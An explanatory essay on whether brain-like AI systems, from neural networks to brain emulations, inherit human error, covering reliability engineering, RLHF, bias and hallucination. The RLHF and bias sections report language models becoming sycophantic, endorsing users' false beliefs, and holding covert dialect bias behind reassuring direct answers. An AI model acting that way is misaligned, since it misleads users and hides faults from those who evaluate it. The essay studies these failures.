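# The reliability of brain-like AI systems and whether they inherit human error

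## What "brain-like" and "reliable" mean, and two kinds of machine error

A brain-like AI system is a machine that copies the structure of brains, their physical way of computing, or the behaviour they produce. Researchers have worked on such machines since the mid-twentieth century, and the artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots and image recognisers descend from that work. People misremember, miscalculate, jump to conclusions and repeat what they hear, so a machine modelled on them might be expected to do the same. But people also land aircraft and perform surgery, and their brains keep working for decades while cells die. Whether likeness to the brain should lower or raise trust in a machine depends a good deal on the kind of likeness, the kind of error and the standard of dependability required.

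### Four senses of "brain-like"

"Brain-like" AI most often means an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple connected units that learns from examples. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces today's large models to the mathematical neuron of McCulloch and Pitts and to Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes a simple version of a unit, in which each connection multiplies its signal by a number called a weight. The unit adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, if two inputs are on, their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8, the sum is 0.9 and the unit fires. If the larger weight is lowered to 0.4, the sum is 0.7 and the unit does not fire.

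A network learns by changing its weights. A training program shows it an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. No engineer chooses the individual weights, and what the network has learned is usually spread across many of them, which is why some people expect it to survive the loss of a few. These networks still bear little resemblance to real brains. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter written for the OECD, Granger grants that parallel units and learning make them far more brain-like than ordinary computers, but counts such features as a small fraction of what brains have. Granger adds that the usual training method needs a kind of error-correction signal that the brain's connections do not carry.

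A machine can also be brain-like in its hardware, even if the program it runs doesn't behave like a person. Neuromorphic chips compute somewhat as neurons do, with many slow processors exchanging brief pulses instead of a few fast ones working through a list of instructions. Kulakov and colleagues give the example of SpiNNaker, which is designed to have 50,000 chips with 20 slow processors on each. It drops any message it cannot forward, to keep traffic from locking up. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), counts "brain-scale neuromorphic systems" among the tools researchers now have.

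Language models are brain-like in what they produce. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well means predicting what people would write, including their mistakes. Developers usually train the model further, either on human ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable results, such as sums and computer programs. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces this method to research on animal conditioning. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers.

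In the most literal sense, a brain-like AI is a scanned and simulated brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

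Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even the claims about flies go beyond what has been done. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon had it "playing" video games. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and reported that the Beat Saber demonstration worked on one music track and made little use of what the virtual fly saw.

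Realistic behaviour proves little about how a system works. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The result walked like a fly but was biologically meaningless. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make the general point that two systems with very different internal representations can produce the same outputs. Evidence that a machine is brain-like in one sense therefore tells us little about whether it is brain-like in other senses.

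### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing responded to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He had proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing took the objection to mean that the interrogator could identify the machine because it would be too good at arithmetic. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would give wrong answers on purpose. One of the paper's sample answers, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, adds 34957 and 70764 to get 105621, which is 100 too low.

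Turing thought the complaint confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working as designed, and it can occur only if somebody attaches a meaning to the output. For example, a machine that typed nothing but "0 = 1" could be working as designed. Turing also considers a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, and writes that "we must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results." Elsewhere in the paper, he describes English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, a mistake that healthy children can make. A network that learns from examples also uses induction, so we should expect errors of conclusion from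 it even when its hardware works properly.

The two kinds of error call for different repairs. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the memory of a server running a language model. If it is the leading exponent bit of a weight of 0.5, stored in the common 32-bit format, the weight jumps to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and the output may turn to nonsense. An engineer can correct this error by running three identical copies of the model and taking the majority answer, since two copies still hold the right weight. Even on sound hardware, though, a model might tell a user that people use only ten per cent of their brains, because its training text repeated that misconception so often. Majority voting doesn't correct this error, because all three copies learned it.

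Engineers call the use of surplus copies redundancy, and they knew its limits long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently, but they require separate designs for lasting design faults. For the ten-per-cent myth, that would mean different training data, corrective training, or a check against a source that does not share the mistake, none of which would protect a memory chip from physical faults.

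Learned systems blur Turing's distinction between the two kinds of error in one respect. An error of functioning is a departure from a machine's design, and a photocopier has a specification that defines its design. Granger observes that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has no such specification and that its makers could not write a precise one, so an error is whatever a person notices afterwards. A language model that repeats a popular myth may be doing what its training rewarded and still fail a user who wanted the truth. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this, since under their definition a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

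### What reliability measures

In everyday speech a reliable machine is one that is usually right. Engineers mean something more exact. The US standards institute, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". As a number, it is the probability of correct service over a stated time and set of conditions:

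R(t) = P(no failure between time 0 and time t, under the stated conditions)

The time interval matters because even rare failures add up. Kulakov and colleagues note that a computer component may run for up to a million hours on average, more than a century, before it fails. At that rate, one of the 705,024 processor cores in the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, would fail about every hour and a half. Errors also add up over the steps of a long task. An assistant that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

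The operating conditions include everything around the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim means nothing unless it defines failure, describes the operating conditions, and gives evidence. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

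Average accuracy, the share of test questions a system gets right, leaves out most of what "reliable" means. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistance and customer service, running each task five times per model. Accuracy rose substantially over that period. A combined reliability score, which covers repeatability, steadiness under changed conditions and the match between confidence and success, rose only a little, and models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base, as the researchers acknowledge, but they are enough to show that accuracy can improve much more than reliability does.

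A robust system keeps its level of performance when its inputs or surroundings are noisy or unusual. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models performed worse when an instruction was merely reworded, even though most handled timeouts and error messages from their software tools well. A fault-tolerant system continues to meet its specification after some of its own parts have failed. An image classifier that kept working after losing a processor but misread a blurred photograph would be fault-tolerant but not robust.

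Graceful degradation is a weaker property than fault tolerance. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as damage grows, instead of failing at once. Suppose a network must classify 90 per cent of images correctly and normally gets 95 per cent right. If it loses one unit in a hundred and drops to 94 per cent, it has tolerated the fault. If it loses one in ten and drops to 80 per cent, it no longer meets its specification, but it has degraded gracefully. If breaking one connection cut its accuracy to zero, that connection would be a single point of failure.

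### Systematic and variable error

Another distinction cuts across Turing's. Suppose a machine estimates the length of a 100-centimetre rod four times and gives 108, 112, 109 and 111. The average is 110. The systematic error, the part that recurs in the same direction on every attempt, is 10 centimetres. The variable error is the scatter around 110. The mean squared error splits exactly into the two parts:

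102.5 = 10² + 2.5

Averaging more estimates shrinks the 2.5, provided the scatter is independent from one attempt to the next. It never touches the 10².

The same thing happens with right and wrong answers. Suppose one machine always answers the same nine questions out of ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong, while another has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each question at each attempt. Both score 90 per cent on average. If a user asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the machine with random lapses rises to 97.2 per cent, while the one with a fixed blind spot stays at 90. The blind spot is not always the worse defect, though, because a user who knows about it can avoid asking the machine the tenth question.

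Either kind of error can be systematic or variable. A memory bit stuck at the wrong value can produce the same error of functioning every time, while an unlucky random choice of the next word can produce an error of conclusion that disappears on a second try. This randomness is hard to eliminate. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, but answers could still vary with factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

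### The inheritance argument

With these terms in place, the worry about brain-like machines can take the form of an argument. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, ask whether taking the brain as a model risks building human flaws into AI, and concede that a naive copy would reproduce "both our strengths and weaknesses". Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. People make mistakes, and many of these are systematic, because they come from the way human minds work.
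2. A machine that copies the mind closely enough to share its abilities also copies whatever produces its mistakes.
3. So a brain-like machine will make human mistakes.
4. Nobody can depend on a machine that makes human mistakes.
5. So nobody can depend on a brain-like machine.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Mineault and colleagues resist premise 2, the claim that abilities and mistakes are inseparable. They propose copying the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation without the known pitfalls. This assumes that researchers can isolate the causes of the good properties, which is not yet well established.

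The plausibility of premise 2 also depends on what "brain-like" means. For a faithful emulation, the premise is true almost by definition. For a language model, it is somewhat plausible because the training text contains human mistakes, though later training may remove some of them. A bare network of simple units shares very little with a human mind, and a neuromorphic chip need not share any habit of thought. Experience also provides an objection, since machines make mistakes that no person would. Granger cites a partly automated car that drove at speed into the side of a truck, which its vision system had apparently mistaken for sky. Such cases count against step 3, the prediction of human mistakes, but they don't make the machine more trustworthy.

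Two rival views reject premise 4, that human mistakes rule out dependability. The first, which Turing expressed in remarks on infallibility, is that any intelligent system must sometimes be wrong, so freedom from error is a standard that no intelligent machine could meet, brain-like or not. The second, held by people who want engineers to copy the brain's tolerance of faulty parts, is that a whole can be more dependable than its components. John von Neumann gave explicit constructions for such systems. This second objection is strongest against errors of functioning. It applies to errors of conclusion only to the extent that the parts, or the copies, do not all make the same mistake.

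## The case that machines modelled on people inherit human error

The premise of the inheritance argument that most needs defending is that a machine which copies people's abilities also copies their mistakes. Its defenders can point to three ways mistakes could pass into a machine: through what people write, what they approve of, and how their brains are built. Writing and approval already shape today's chatbots, but brain structure would pass on mistakes only in a faithful emulation of a brain.

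### Copying what people write

In the first stage of training, a language model's score depends on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true. The usual score, cross-entropy, is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next. Suppose that 30 per cent of the texts on some question repeat a misconception and the other 70 per cent give the right answer. If the model gives the misconception a probability of q, its average penalty is

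−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the misconception a probability of q = 0.3. A model that gave it a probability of only 1 per cent would be right nearly all the time, yet its penalty would be 1.39, more than twice as high. Training therefore pushes the model towards making the mistake as often as people do.

How often a user sees the mistake also depends on how the software picks an answer. If 30 per cent of the texts contain the misconception, software that draws at random from the learned probabilities repeats it 30 per cent of the time, while software that always picks the most likely answer never does. If 60 per cent of the texts contain it, a random draw is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the most likely answer is wrong every time. Developers can also choose something in between by setting a "temperature" T. The software raises each probability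 to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 1 gives the random draw, and as T approaches zero the software picks the most likely answer almost every time.

| Texts with the misconception | Wrong answers at T = 1 | Wrong answers at T = 0.5 | Wrong answers when always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

So imitation can reduce human error or amplify it. A low temperature filters out mistakes that only a minority of people make, but it also causes the model to consistently repeat mistakes that the majority makes. A developer who doesn't know which questions the majority gets wrong can't pick a temperature that suits every question.

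The percentages also change with the wording of the prompt, because the model predicts what would follow that wording. A question worded like one on an exam resembles texts in which the misconception is probably rare. But users who already hold the misconception are likely to word their questions as other believers do, so they are likely to get an answer that repeats it.

### Copying what people approve of

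The later training on human ratings usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A training program fits a reward model, typically a second network, which gives each answer a number. The program adjusts the numbers until the differences between them match the raters' choices.
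3. Further training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

In this process, information about whether an answer is true comes only from the raters. If they can't tell that a fluent answer is false, the reward model can't learn that it is, and the last step may make such answers more common.

Mistakes of this kind need not stay the size they were. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters like answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into a probability of preference:

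P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters shown both answers prefer the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. The formula then gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised version of the last step, the best available policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β measures how strongly the training favours high reward. The model then agrees with the false belief 39 per cent of the time at β = 1, 76 per cent at β = 5 and 96 per cent at β = 10, so strong training can turn a modest preference among raters into near-certain agreement.

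The same arithmetic can also favour the truth. If 60 per cent of raters preferred the correction, agreement would fall to about 5 per cent at β = 5. The effect is also small when the original model almost never agrees with the falsehood. However, real answers vary more than this example allows, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make the model agree more often even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and reward gaps shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

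Human raters seem more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found this tendency in preference data from the AI company Anthropic. The paper also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

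Raters are swayed by more than flattery. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesised that people judge confidently worded statements as more likely to be true. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, lists a "prefix bias", in which an answer's opening words unduly influence raters. Ratings can also be inconsistent. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of text and audio, the reliability of a single rater's judgement of text was only 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and good agreement required about nine raters. In both formats, raters also favoured whichever answer they met last. Using more raters makes the ratings more consistent but does not remove this preference.

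Developers can correct for a bias that they have identified. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops this training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They also point out that some rewards don't depend on opinion, such as those from a program's automated tests or from a proof checker. If such a reward favours wrong answers, the cause is a badly specified check, not raters' preferences. Inheriting error through human approval is therefore a much smaller concern in mathematics and programming than in medical advice or politics, where a user's satisfaction is easy to measure but the truth is often hard to establish.

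### Copying the brain itself

A brain emulation would inherit mistakes more directly. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for one that would behave "in essentially the same way" as the original. They think builders could build it from a database of the brain's parts and connections, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding the whole brain.

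Copying a brain without understanding it is convenient for engineers, but they cannot then leave out the errors, because they cannot tell which parts produce good judgement and which produce bad, if the two are even separate. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap counts a copy as an emulation of an individual if it keeps most of the person's memories and skills and its activity is more like that of the person's brain than of any other. An emulation of a doctor who tends to settle on the first plausible diagnosis would presumably have the same tendency. The roadmap allows for some divergence caused by noise, but only within the range one would expect from the original.

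Some lapses might still be avoidable. The roadmap mentions back-up copies, and an operator could in principle restart the emulated doctor from a rested state before every shift. This would help with mistakes caused by fatigue, but not with those caused by a fixed habit of reasoning, because the habit would still be there after every restart.

The machines that the argument from emulation describes are still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest anyone has come is about 80 per cent of the brain, in larval zebrafish. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Januszewski and Jain (2026),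 announcing the male fruit fly map in *A connectomics milestone*, write that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers emulations of insect-sized brains possible within the decade, and the Allen Institute estimates that a human one is a few decades away.

Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out much of what a person's mistakes probably depend on. Mineault notes that the diagram records how many connections join two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. One well-known fly simulation therefore gave every neuron the same properties and scaled all the connections by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems used a model of this kind to control a virtual fly body that walks, grooms and feeds. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges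 that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, although a living fly responds differently to the same taste when it is hungry. A model without hunger can't inherit the mistakes hunger causes, and it is not yet a faithful copy of the fly.

### Bias that survives the attempt to remove it

The fullest recent statement of the view that machines modelled on people inherit human error is *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (July 2026). It claims that human bias in language models is hidden and comes partly from the effort to align them with human preferences. It also claims that models amplify this bias, that the bias grows from one generation of models to the next, and that it passes back to the people who use them.

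Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place, partly because the people who supply the preferences have implicit biases of their own. Several widely used models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. But when the only cue was a person's dialect, the models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs more often than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing. The models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare this to people who sincerely reject prejudice and still act on it.

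The dialect results are good evidence that alignment training fails to remove hidden bias, but weaker evidence that it helps to spread bias. The commentary acknowledges that the training reduces overt bias. The training may well make the remaining bias harder to find, since a tester who asks the model about its attitudes will get a reassuring answer.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues question the common reply that models merely mirror their training data, so developers should clean it. They welcome cleaner data but doubt that it would be enough, and they offer three kinds of evidence. First, studies typically find larger biases in models' outputs than in the training data or the people who produced it, including several classic reasoning errors that psychologists study in people. Second, some biases seem to have no source in the data. In selection tasks, for example, models developed preferences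 among invented social groups even though the experimenters had controlled the candidates' actual quality. Third, many biases appear to have grown in later models.

This evidence doesn't all support the same conclusion. A bias towards a group that never existed is a reason to distrust the model, but the model can't have inherited it from people's opinions of that group. The commentary's other example of a new bias is that language models prefer text written by language models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a simpler explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, who found that this apparent self-preference is a preference for text the model can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Human raters also prefer familiar text. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also found that the later stages of training, which use ratings, barely strengthened this preference when a model judged other texts, so the raters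 probably didn't cause it.

The evidence of amplification should also be treated with caution. In the dialect study, the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that people today openly state, but people may hold worse views than they admit. Most of the studies behind the claim that bias grows across model generations date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models may have broken the trend. Lehr, one of the three who wrote the commentary, owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning systems, though they declare that the company did not fund the commentary and does not build language models.

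The claim about users rests on hiring experiments. People who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. From this, Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer a loop in which biased outputs shape human decisions, those decisions influence new text and ratings, and developers train the next model on them. The experiments show that bias can pass from machine to person. The rest of the loop is plausible, but the experiments don't measure its size, and data filtering or different training could interrupt it. Even so, people's failure to resist moderate bias is a problem for anyone who relies on human reviewers to catch it.

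### Imitators that outperform their teachers

The best reply to the inheritance view is that a language model imitates many people rather than one, and their separate errors may cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on the written moves of human games on Lichess, a chess website, leaving out any players above a chosen rating. The models received no rules, no view of the board and no information about which moves were good. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

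Chess models that had learned only from players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at a level of about 1500, but only at a very low temperature, where a model almost always chooses its likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in their setting. A perfect imitator that draws at random from what it has learned performs exactly as well as the average of the players it learned from, and an average can't exceed the best of them. If three players find the right move in 60, 70 and 80 per cent of positions, the imitator finds it in 70 per cent. Choosing the likeliest move instead amounts to a majority vote among the players, so a weak player's blunder is discarded if most of the others would have avoided it. The gains were therefore concentrated in a small number of positions, and the chance of winning, averaged over all positions, rose by only about two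 percentage points.

A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players near the top of that range choose moves that are too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 fail to see some things, and a vote among them doesn't reveal what they all miss. The variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation, although the researchers could measure it only in positions that occurred often, mainly in openings and endgames.

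Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested factual knowledge rather than chess. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. This was possible because the researchers had drawn each expert's false beliefs independently. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common.

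Real misconceptions are rarely scattered like that. If 30 of those 80 had repeated the same myth, it would have received more votes than the truth, 30 to 20, while falling well short of a majority. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always correct the imitator. How often people make the same mistake matters more than how often they are wrong, and the cognitive biases that worry defenders of the inheritance view are by definition mistakes that people make in the same direction.

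A model trained on human text can partly avoid inheriting common errors, because people write more about what they know. Suppose that 1,000 members of the public each write one text on a question and 600 of them repeat a myth, while 50 specialists write ten correct texts each. The myth then appears in 600 of the 1,500 texts, or 40 per cent, so a model that gives the most likely answer is right even though most people are wrong. Abreu and colleagues also found this effect in their invented world. With enough experts writing mostly about their own subjects, the model became highly accurate, although each expert knew only a small part of the whole. The effect fails when specialists don't write about the question. Few neuroscientists spend much time refuting the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and many other people repeat it.

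A model might also combine facts that no single person had put together and reach a conclusion that everyone it learned from had missed. In principle, this could expose a shared mistake if the mistake contradicts other things people know. Abreu and colleagues got their model to answer questions that required two experts' knowledge, but for that experiment they had removed all false statements from the training text. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model can reason its way out of a falsehood that most of its sources repeat, which is a harder problem. If the specialists share the mistake too, the right answer may hardly appear in the text, and the correction has to come from something other than human testimony, such as a measurement or a proof.

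## The case that any intelligent system must sometimes be wrong

Some argue that a machine's mistakes come from the work that intelligent systems do, such as generalising from a few cases or deciding before time runs out, and not only from the people it imitates. On this view, people make mistakes because they do this work, and a machine would make some too, even if it had perfect teachers or resembled no human being.

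### Turing on infallible machines

Turing set out this view in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Its best-known remark, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, is "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Turing observed that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques and that their colleagues give them another chance, and he asked for the same fairness towards machines. He said several theorems came close to ruling out an infallible intelligent machine, but they put no limit on how much intelligence a fallible one could show.

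One of these theorems was his own, from 1936. In modern terms, suppose a programmer offers a program called Checker, which reads any other program and answers either "it stops" or "it runs forever". A sceptic then writes a program called Contrary, which submits its own text to Checker and does the opposite of what Checker predicts:

1. If Checker answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever.
2. If Checker answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops.

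Both answers are wrong, so Checker must either answer the question wrongly or never answer it. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on speed. A better Checker doesn't help either, because the sceptic can write a new Contrary for it.

In his 1950 paper, Turing responded to what he called the mathematical objection, that such results show minds to be superior to machines. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of similar limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to feel very superior, and that catching out one machine does not show superiority over all machines, since another might answer the same question correctly. A similar question can trap a person, and few people would conclude from this that the person cannot think. If Alice must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?",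 either answer will be wrong, though anyone listening can then tell what the right answer was.

In a talk from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing predicted machines that would simulate the human mind very closely. He expected them to sometimes make mistakes and sometimes produce new and interesting statements. He also suggested that mathematicians who sometimes find an entirely new method will unavoidably make mistakes, and remarked that the most reliable people seldom find one. This is an observation about people and doesn't follow from the 1936 theorem. A machine could in principle try risky methods and report only the results that passed a check.

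### Learning from too little evidence

Contrary is a peculiar program, and a machine might work for years without meeting anything like it. Induction from limited data causes mistakes on much more ordinary questions. Suppose a warehouse receives equal numbers of large crates from two orchards. At the first orchard 70 per cent of the apples are sweet, and at the second 30 per cent. One crate has lost its label, and a machine must name the orchard after testing three apples picked at random. The best rule is to name the first orchard if at least two of the three are sweet. If the crate did come from the first orchard, the chance of finding fewer than two sweet apples is

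0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216

The opposite mistake is equally likely, so the machine is wrong about 22 per cent of the time, even though its reasoning and hardware are sound. No other rule does better. Testing eleven apples reduces the error rate to about 8 per cent, and testing more reduces it further, but any finite sample may be misleading.

More data helps a learner judge the apples in an orchard because each apple carries some information about the rest. Other facts, such as strangers' birthdays, have no pattern that would let a learner work out one from another, so memorising a million of them doesn't help with the next.

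### Mistakes that cost less than avoiding them

A thinker with enough evidence can still lack the time to use it. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, argued that people can't compare all their options, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A house buyer who takes the first acceptable house will sometimes miss a better one, but viewing every house could take so long that the buyer never moves.

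The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that simple rules can be more accurate than elaborate ones, as well as quicker. This is possible because mean squared error is the square of the systematic error plus the variable error. Suppose a simple forecasting rule has a systematic error of 3 and a variable error of 4, while an elaborate rule has no systematic error but a variable error of 20, because it has many adjustable numbers and fits them to chance patterns in a small sample. The simple rule's total is 3² + 4 = 13, which is lower than the elaborate rule's 20. With ten times as much data, the variable errors shrink to about 0.4 and 2, so the simple rule's total is 9.4 and the elaborate rule's is only 2. A biased rule that is the right choice for someone with little experience can therefore be the wrong one for a machine trained on far more data.

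The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths treat some human biases as the result of making the best use of limited thinking time. One example is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to the figure they started from. Suppose the true value is 100, the starting figure is 60, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. Each unit of error carries a penalty of 1 point, and each round of thought carries a penalty of 3.

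| Rounds of thought | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

The policy that loses the fewest points is to stop after three rounds and answer 95. That answer is too low, and the thinker will make the same error every time it starts from 60. Better design wouldn't remove this error unless it also reduced the points lost per round of thinking. If each round lost 0.3 points instead of 3, the best policy would be seven rounds, which would leave an error of only 0.3.

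This supports the view that bias need not come from human ancestry, since any system whose thinking uses time or energy has a reason to stop early. But it also implies that a fast computer should have much smaller biases of this kind than a person. The loss from thinking longer is hard to measure, and a theorist who is free to choose its size can make almost any bias look efficient. Even a policy that is efficient on average can be a bad one for a surgeon, for whom an error does far more harm than another minute's thought.

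### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models provide a more exact test of whether mistakes need human ancestry, because mathematicians can ask what would happen if the training text contained no mistakes at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a model would still produce falsehoods. They use "hallucination" for a plausible false statement, and their theorem is about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, the prediction of text. The version that appeared in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, states it as follows:

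err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are false statements picked at random. The test counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible.
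- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements together and the share of real text that they make up.

The inequality means that a calibrated model which can't distinguish true statements from false ones will also produce false ones. For example, if one person's birthday is missing from the training text and a model always names a date, there is one valid statement and 364 false ones. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Every date is therefore below the threshold of 1/364, which makes δ zero and means the model rejects even the right date. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

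A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. This is consistent with the inequality because δ rises to 1 when the model puts all its probability on a phrase that, in this example, the source text never uses for that person. Ordinary training tends to push δ towards zero, because if the model gives the accepted statements too much or too little probability as a group, rescaling their probabilities lowers the cross-entropy penalty.

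The proof treats two kinds of test mistake separately. Each false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output, which is more than twice its probability in the test, 1/(2|E|). The other mistakes are valid statements that the model fails to accept. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements can make up only a small part of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so falsehoods make up the rest.

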